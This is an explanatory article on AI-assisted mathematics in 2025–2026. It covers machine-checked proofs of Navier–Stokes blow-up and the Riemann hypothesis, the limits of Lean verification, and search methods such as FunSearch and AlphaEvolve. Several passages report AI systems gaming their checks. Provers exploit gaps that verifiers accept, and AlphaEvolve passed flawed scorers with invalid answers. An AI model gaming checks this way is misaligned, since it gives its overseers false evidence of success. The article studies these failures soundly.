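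Some experts may also regard the external force as a loophole. The proof meets the terms Clay wrote down, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with nothing pushing it. In September, it was unclear whether anyone could extend the method to that case, because the method depends on the force.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have settled the unforced case in a 79-page paper that they wrote with heavy use of AI. They used a different approach, which Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as one of the expected paths to the result. It starts from a numerical approximation to a discretely self-similar flow, which repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller sizes. If each repetition is half as large and twice as fast as the last, it takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes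 one second, all of them together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. The speed doubles infinitely many times in that period, so it becomes infinite.

A computer can only approximate such a flow, and an approximation might blow up even if no exact solution does. The second half of the argument therefore uses perturbation theory, which studies how small changes affect a solution, to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. This proof requires rigorous bounds on the numerical errors.

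The claim is not yet confirmed. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a Lean formalization but held back a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step. They say they will release the file later, but it was still missing several days afterward, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the result. Tao finds the general strategy broadly clear but says the proof still needs a professionally written version.

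With heavy AI assistance, Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu have written a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up without an external force. They have also formalized the proof in Lean. OpenAI's agents had answered the same question in September.

### Successes and attempts

OpenAI's effort in September began with six open Clay problems and solved one, Navier–Stokes. The researchers moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so this result is not a fair measure of how hard those five are for such a system. The five included the Yang–Mills problem, from particle physics, and the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

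Erdős's problems provide a larger sample. Bloom's website lists around 1,000 of them, and about 380 had solutions by September 2025. Roughly 50 more were solved during a few months in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by both. Even if AI had solved all 50, that would be only about 8% of the problems then open. Several of the solutions were a few pages long or no harder than a challenging homework exercise. The unit-distance conjecture was a much harder problem, but its disproof doesn't show that the remaining ones are within reach. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who helped to check the disproof, suspects the model was lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly direct approach. He also expects such cases to be less rare than people think.

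Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes OpenAI's release of 706 results in October. The release is some evidence for that expectation, and its size shows that the successes are no longer isolated. To estimate how likely a system is to solve the next problem, one would also need to know how many problems it attempted and how much computing it used on each.

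Even the number of successes can be wrong if nobody checks whether the solutions are new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. He withdrew the claim after Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions in published papers. Bloom's website had listed the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers. A proof checker would not have caught this mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

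## What a machine-checked proof leaves unsettled

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, and the kernel has no bugs, the statement in the code is a theorem. But the kernel can't check whether that statement is the one people care about, and it doesn't compare the code with the paper published alongside it. It will also accept a proof that no person understands.

A mathematician who formalizes a proof by hand usually deals with some of this, but language models now write formal proofs faster than anyone can read them. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of code. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

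### A wrong statement with a valid proof

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. In Lean, the conjecture that there are can take this form:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

In words, for every natural number *n* there is a number *p* such that *p* is greater than *n*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Now suppose a translator writes "implies" in place of the first "and":

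`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)`

This version only requires a *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Setting *p* = 0 works for every *n*. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition is false, and in logic an implication with a false condition is true. The kernel accepts this one-line proof, but the proof has nothing to do with primes.

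A mistake can also make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This error is less dangerous, since nobody can prove the false statement. But a program that also tries to disprove statements, as AlphaProof does, would refute it immediately, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

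Definitions can hide the same kind of error. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry", meaning without the keyword that marks a missing proof. A reader, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, as a stub, and a theorem about a placeholder proves nothing about the real function.

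Provers are especially prone to finding such gaps, because training rewards them for whatever the verifier accepts. NanoProof's 12 incorrect proofs are a documented case, though the fault there was in the checking rather than the statement. A badly translated problem offers the same kind of shortcut.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The most demanding test of these safeguards so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

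ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended this function to complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 he conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. Those other zeros control how irregularly the primes are spaced. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, about 3,100 fewer than the standard estimate. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate grows only slightly faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

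Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof itself consists of 175,187 files with 17,374,215 lines of Lean, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge conceded, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure, but Alpöge said three days later that it had been a joke.

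Alpöge says he steered Claude towards the right approach, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, 2026). Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis about curves by using polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one through a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The work took from 6 October to 16 November. So a specialist chose the direction, and the model seems to have supplied a central idea as well as the labour. This account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, who announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut,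 but the proof's validity doesn't depend on the account.

### Four questions about the code

Eight days before the release, Buzzard listed four things to check before believing such a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied his list and declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. In this case, people had settled that before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Under that statement, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement has to exclude 1 because ζ is infinite there and Mathlib gives it a stand-in value. Mathlib does this because a function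 in Lean must have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted these definitions.

Other theorems are much harder to state. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove.

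Next, the code has to compile, which means Lean can process all of it without an error. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Within a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled his library and all obtained the same export file, which contains the whole proof in raw form.

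A library that compiles may still prove something other than the intended theorem. It could define a different statement and name it `RiemannHypothesis`, and the last line would still look right to a reader. Volunteers therefore wrote a file that contains the intended statement and imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. A library could also add an axiom that assumes what it is supposed to prove. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

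That leaves the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed how a bug in Lean, since fixed, made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear checked. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents are very effective at finding such vulnerabilities, including in the kernel. The community therefore ran several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. It ran them on the export file, where any malicious code in Alpöge's library could not interfere.

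Two of these kernels come with proofs of their own. Claude wrote con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, provided that set theory is consistent. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to produce con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a kernel written by Claude now checks a proof by Claude. The kernels from other programmers give some protection against this. One of them, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

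Some of the longest runs had not finished by 22 November, according to Maier. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's test of this version took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had substantiated a fundamental error as of the end of November. Very little doubt therefore remains that the hypothesis is true. The Clay Institute's conditions for its prize, including the two-year wait, still apply.

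People wrote the statement, chose the tests and decided what would count as passing, though Rubinstein checked the original library with Claude's help. The whole process took days, whereas referees can take years over a long paper.

### When the paper and the code differ

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, the right answer by a wrong method. Lean would confirm that 16/64 = 1/4 by doing the arithmetic, but that wouldn't justify cancelling digits. Similarly, the Lean code released with a long paper can prove the paper's result even if the argument in the paper is wrong.

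Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the easier one, the theorem already has a correct formal statement, and the AI succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the AI must translate a whole text faithfully, including each definition and each step of the argument. An AI doing the easier task can replace a faulty step with a different one that works, so its success shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof is correct.

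Anders Hansen, who led the study at the University of Cambridge, believes the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If Hansen and OpenAI are both right, the theorem is proved, but the Lean check does not verify the proof in the paper. Mathematicians would study that written proof, and it could contain a gap that Lean never checked.

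Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving its ambiguities in general is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. No translator can therefore be right about every possible text, but a particular paper may still be translatable, just as programmers can show that many ordinary programs finish. The study's examples of actual mistranslations are therefore more worrying in practice than the theorem.

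OpenAI's large release of 6 October shows how common mismatches can be. It consists of 722 manuscripts, which Understanding AI counts as 706 results, and the models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Only 290 manuscripts came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, Buzzard writes, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. It has since retracted three manuscripts, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Buzzard sees no reason to expect the other proofs to fail his tests, but when he wrote in November, nobody had yet run the tests on many of them.

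### Whether an unread proof is enough

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who uses one of them needs only to know that the hypothesis is true, and for that purpose a proof in 17 million unreadable lines is as good as an elegant one. Hales is close to this view. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Mathematicians already depend on proofs they haven't read. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes that no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Several independent kernels are probably a better authority than a journal's referees on the narrow question of whether a proof has a gap.

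Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, accepts results checked in Lean but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians come to understand a claim by doubting it. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, fails, and becomes convinced that a line can cross at most twice. A Lean certificate for the same fact would not give the reader that picture. Friedman also objects that people treated OpenAI's 722 results as solved problems the day they were released, before mathematicians had a chance to examine them.

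The strongest criticism comes from people who build formal proofs themselves. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In February, the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for a theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team found it easier to discard the code and start again than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues also see little lasting value in Claude's 13 million lines formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem beforehand. They agree that Navier–Stokes was different, because the Lean code gave mathematicians a reason to believe an argument they could hardly follow.

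Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof. Terence Tao said in March that problems like this are prized partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. The Fields medallists made a similar point in their September letter. On this view, most of the proof's value will come only when people have extracted its ideas.

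The dispute matters less if explanations follow quickly, because releasing an unread proof then does little harm. If they don't, the release may discourage the people who would have supplied one. Avigad and colleagues fear that a rush to formalize everything would weaken the incentives for good research. Alessandro Maria Masullo circulated a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still working through it. Now that a checked proof exists, he has less to gain from finishing his own, even if it turns out to be correct and easier to learn from.

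The laboratories' record on explanation is mixed. In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic released the result with a concise note for experts by two of its mathematicians, who had studied the proof. Avigad and colleagues praise this work and OpenAI's unit-distance work because other mathematicians built on both. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Outsiders cannot check the 1,147-page proof because the company is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

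### Shorter proofs and readable ones

Lean makes it fairly safe to shorten a proof, because the checker rejects any cut that removes a necessary step. Sernau's 76,000-line version is less than half a percent of the original's length, and a second edition of about 300,000 lines is meant to be easier to read. But Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cautions that a shorter computer proof is still very different from an argument written for people.

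The general plan of the proof is fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three parts. The first and hardest proves an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would eventually violate this bound, so there are no such zeros. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. If *s* is a non-trivial zero, so is 1 − *s*, so a non-trivial zero with a real part less than 1/2 would have a partner with a real part greater than 1/2, which the second part rules out.

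One idea behind the bound is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be 0 or at least 1,000 in size, so showing it is smaller than 1,000 proves it is 0. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Rubinstein has been writing an account of this part with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright.

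Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are meant to follow the argument step by step. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person has fully reviewed either. A readable version produced this way could differ from the Lean proof, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does, so readers will have to check the explanation as well.

Others have started to use the method. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to certain Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of the zeta function in larger number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and adds exactly three assumptions, all of which Axiom had declared. Each is supposed to be a published theorem, but someone still has to confirm that the formal versions match the originals.

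## How far brute-force search can reach

A proof checker such as Lean accepts any correct proof, however a program found it. In principle, a program could therefore write out every possible sequence of symbols, shortest first, until Lean accepted one. It would eventually find a proof if one exists, but with *b* symbols to choose from there are *b*ᵈ sequences of length *d*, so this is practical only for very short proofs.

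Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 30 moves available at each step. A brute-force search would have to cover 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 11 trillion years. Now suppose a trained model ranks the moves so well that the search explores only about 1.5 of them per step, a number called the effective branching factor. Since 1.5²⁰ is about 3,300, a program as fast as AlphaGo Zero, which ran about 4,000 simulations per second, would finish in under a second.

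The number of possibilities in a guided search still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A 100-step proof would require checking 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, possibilities, which would take the same program three million years. But guided search benefits far more from extra computing, since a thousand times more lets it look 17 steps further ahead, compared with two for brute-force search.

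### Searching through all programs

In 1973, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs no knowledge of the problem but is, in one sense, the best possible. It runs all possible programs side by side rather than trying answers directly, and a verifier checks whatever the programs produce. Each program of *l* bits (zeros and ones) gets a share of 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. If some program of *l* bits finds a correct answer in *t* steps, including the check, Levin's search finds one in roughly 2ˡ × *t* steps. For example, if a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about a million.

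Any cleverer method is a program, so it is on Levin's list and can beat his search by at most a factor of 2ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is enormous for any program of realistic length. A 300-character program at 8 bits per character has 2,400 bits, and 2²⁴⁰⁰ is about 10⁷²².

Levin's search prioritizes programs by length alone, favoring short ones. A language model can provide a better way to prioritize them. If the model writes a suitable program with probability *q*, it needs about 1/*q* attempts on average, whereas Levin's search needs 2ˡ for a program *l* bits long. A model trained on a great deal of code might write a useful 300-character program once in a million attempts, which is often enough to make the search feasible.

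### Problems that exhaustive search has settled

Searching every case has solved some large problems. One was whether all positive whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the answer is no, because such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

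There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ (about 10²³⁵⁵) ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, so no computer could try them one by one. The solver instead colours a few numbers and works out the consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². Eventually, some number has to be both red and blue. The solver then identifies the choices that caused the conflict and never combines them again. If 20 choices caused it, that rules out 2⁷⁸⁰⁵ colourings.

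The researchers also designed rules for choosing which numbers to colour first, and used them to split the problem into about a million parts. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked. The search accounted for every colouring, but it wasn't brute force in the strict sense, because logic and human-designed rules allowed it to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

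Proving that no better answer exists often takes far more work than finding the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. Closing the 69-unit gap took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. This work proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest of roughly 10⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes.

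Both problems have a finite number of cases. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, so a program that checked them one at a time could have disproved it but never proved it.

### Language models that propose programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a DeepMind system that uses a language model to guide a search through programs. The language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one. A scorer runs the new program and measures how good its answer is. Programs with high scores go into a database, and the system picks examples from it for the next request, while the language model itself does not change.

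The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are easiest to explain with the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards without a set has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

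FunSearch searched for a function that assigns priorities to the cards, instead of searching through the 2⁶⁵⁶¹ collections. People wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each card that doesn't complete a set. The language model only had to write the priority function, and the score was the size of the resulting collection. This search was much smaller because a short function can describe a large, highly regular collection, but it still took on the order of a million attempts.

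AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines and typically needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method, which Volker Strassen discovered in 1969, takes 49.

The broadest test so far is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Often the team had AlphaEvolve write a search program rather than an answer. One request to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials by ordinary code, so the model guided a search that was otherwise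 close to brute force. For some problems, AlphaEvolve also turned its answers for small cases into a formula that works for every size.

In the study, AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture about the roots of polynomials. This is only weak evidence that those conjectures are true, because a guided search can miss counterexamples outside the areas it is guided toward.

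AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in the scorers. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, but a program can test only finitely many points. The function −sin²(π*x*) is 0 at every whole number and negative everywhere else, so a scorer that tested only whole numbers would accept it. Georgiev and colleagues had to make the scorers stricter after encountering faults of this kind. A scorer that works well for ten human proposals may be useless for a million automatic ones, because a system is more likely to find a fault the more candidates it tries.

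How much the evolution itself contributes is uncertain. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared such systems with much simpler methods, including one that asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The simple methods did as well or better at improving mathematical bounds. The results depended mainly on how people had set up the space of possible programs and what they had put in the prompt. So for the cap sets, the decision to search for a priority function may have mattered more than how FunSearch recombined its attempts.

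### Many attempts at one problem

Asking a model the same question many times also works outside mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and with 250 attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56%. Automatic tests could identify the successful attempts. On mathematics problems without a verifier, methods such as taking the most common answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though correct answers continued to appear.

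The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success when *p* = 0.01, but only a 0.01% chance when *p* = 0.000001. To estimate pass@*k* for a model, researchers usually have it make *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include at least one correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, because 56 of the 120 possible selections contain only wrong answers.

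This measure is central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning teaches a language model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts, up to 1,024 in some tests. These invented figures for two problems show how this can happen.

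| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model reliable on problem A but eliminated the rare approach that sometimes solved problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current training methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

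One objection is that luck inflates pass@*k* for large *k*. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and by this measure the trained models kept an advantage. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some solutions to the hardest problems, and found correct reasoning for most of them. Lean avoids the problem because it requires a proof, not just an answer.

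Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied differently in *ProRL*. They trained a small language model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded almost every time on some tasks where the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. But on some mathematics problems that the original model could already solve, training reduced the variety of answers, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

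Reinforcement learning can in principle take a system far beyond its starting ability, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, whose initial random network would not have beaten a professional in any realistic number of games. The finding by Yue and colleagues therefore probably reflects how developers were training language models in 2025, rather than a general limit. Sharpening alone can also make a great difference on long problems. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries. If training raises that to 90% per step, an attempt succeeds about once in eight tries. The model could already take every step before training, but nobody could have run enough attempts to see it finish the proof.

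### Limits on finding proofs

A better algorithm might remove the need for search. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. He wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², a machine could replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions.

Gödel's problem is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given the right evidence, which here is the proof. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, though most experts think they differ.

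Finding a proof of bounded length is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. For any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, a solution and its check together form a short proof that the puzzle can be solved. A program that could quickly find short proofs could therefore solve any such puzzle. If P and NP differ, no algorithm finds short proofs efficiently in every case.

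Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that, with no limit on proof length, no program can decide in every case whether a statement is provable. So no computable formula can give the maximum length of the shortest proof for provable statements of a given size. If there were such a formula, a program could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. A year of searching without finding a proof therefore doesn't show, in general, whether one is close or exists at all.

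Both results concern the worst case, but mathematicians tend to work on conjectures that resemble theorems they know rather than on random statements. A trained model can use those resemblances.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, there could still be algorithms much faster than brute force. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that no algorithm is dramatically faster than brute force for a central problem called 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which is an "or" of up to three variables or their opposites. The colouring problem above is an example. If *r*₃ means that 3 is red, the triple 3, 4, 5 gives the conditions "*r*₃ or *r*₄ or *r*₅" and "not *r*₃ or not *r*₄ or not *r*₅".

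Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes about φⁿ steps, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618). For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 10²¹, but the growth is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* > 0. If it is true, researchers could still lower the exponent, but not below *cn*.

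Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains a note that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier on why people believed several problems to be hard. One reason he gave for each was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which he said was worth noting but was not mathematical evidence. But Ryan Williams of MIT had long publicly doubted ETH, and he told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

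He was responding to OpenAI's announcement on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had proved ETH false. The model had found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic released its own refutation within about a day of the announcement.

OpenAI's proof gives an algorithm that counts all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, which also shows whether there are any. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time for *n* variables and *m* conditions as

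(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

O(·) hides constant factors. The ratio log log *n* / √log *n* replaces *c* and approaches zero extremely slowly as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, so the algorithm would be slower than trying every assignment. For 10³⁰ variables it is about 0.67, slightly better than the 0.69 of the 1985 algorithm. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the Lean proof establishes a weaker bound, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. This larger ratio also approaches zero, so the weaker bound is enough to refute ETH. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, cites outside estimates that the algorithm behind the checked bound gains an advantage only beyond about 10²³⁸⁹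 variables, a problem too large for any computer to store.

#### Whether the refutation is right

OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to organise an independent examination. They agreed but wrote that their participation should not be taken as certification, and they asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI promised to publish. By 7 November, according to Alkan, volunteers had rechecked both companies' Lean proofs with independent tools. Neither company had formalized the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one, so outside researchers did this in the first days of November. The reviewers still had to decide whether the definitions in the code express ETH as textbooks state it, and whether the paper's sharper bound, which Lean had not fully checked, is correct.

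Other researchers have since made the result easier to check. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly wrote simplified versions of the argument. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches. Specialists can check this proof by reading it, without relying on Lean code. With two machine-checked proofs as well, ETH is very probably false, whatever the status of the formal review.

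#### What it changes

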